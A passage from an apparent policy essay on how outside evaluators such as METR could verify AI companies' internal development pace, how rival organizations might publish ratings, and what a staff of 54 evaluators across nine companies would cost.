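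Splitting the work also leaves the verifier dependent on access. Anthropic would know that METR's figures led to the grade, even if somebody else published it. The publisher could offset this by accepting only verifiers that can publish without approval, interview staff in private, and state what they haven't seen. Findings from an evaluator at Anthropic's lowest level of access wouldn't count, so Anthropic would still get the penalty for non-disclosure if it chose a more obedient evaluator.

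If the facts were public, more than one organization could also publish ratings. The Future of Life Institute might give a company a D for gaining 30 points in a year, while an organization that cares more about medical progress might not object to the same gain. Readers could then tell that the two disagree about the value of speed, not about how fast the company is moving. The institute's campaigning would matter less because it couldn't influence the measurements.

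The cost looks manageable. Six evaluators at each of the nine companies in the institute's index would be 54 people. At $400,000 each, including overheads, they would cost about $22 million a year. This is less than a third of what METR raised in six months, though METR has promised that money to other work as well.

Getting all nine companies to agree would be harder. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and its employee Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", Freedom Bunker reports. No outsider has published an estimate of internal pace for Google or the Chinese developers comparable to METR's for Anthropic. Until someone does, a rater could publish a verified internal figure for Anthropic but would have to write "not verified" for the rest.
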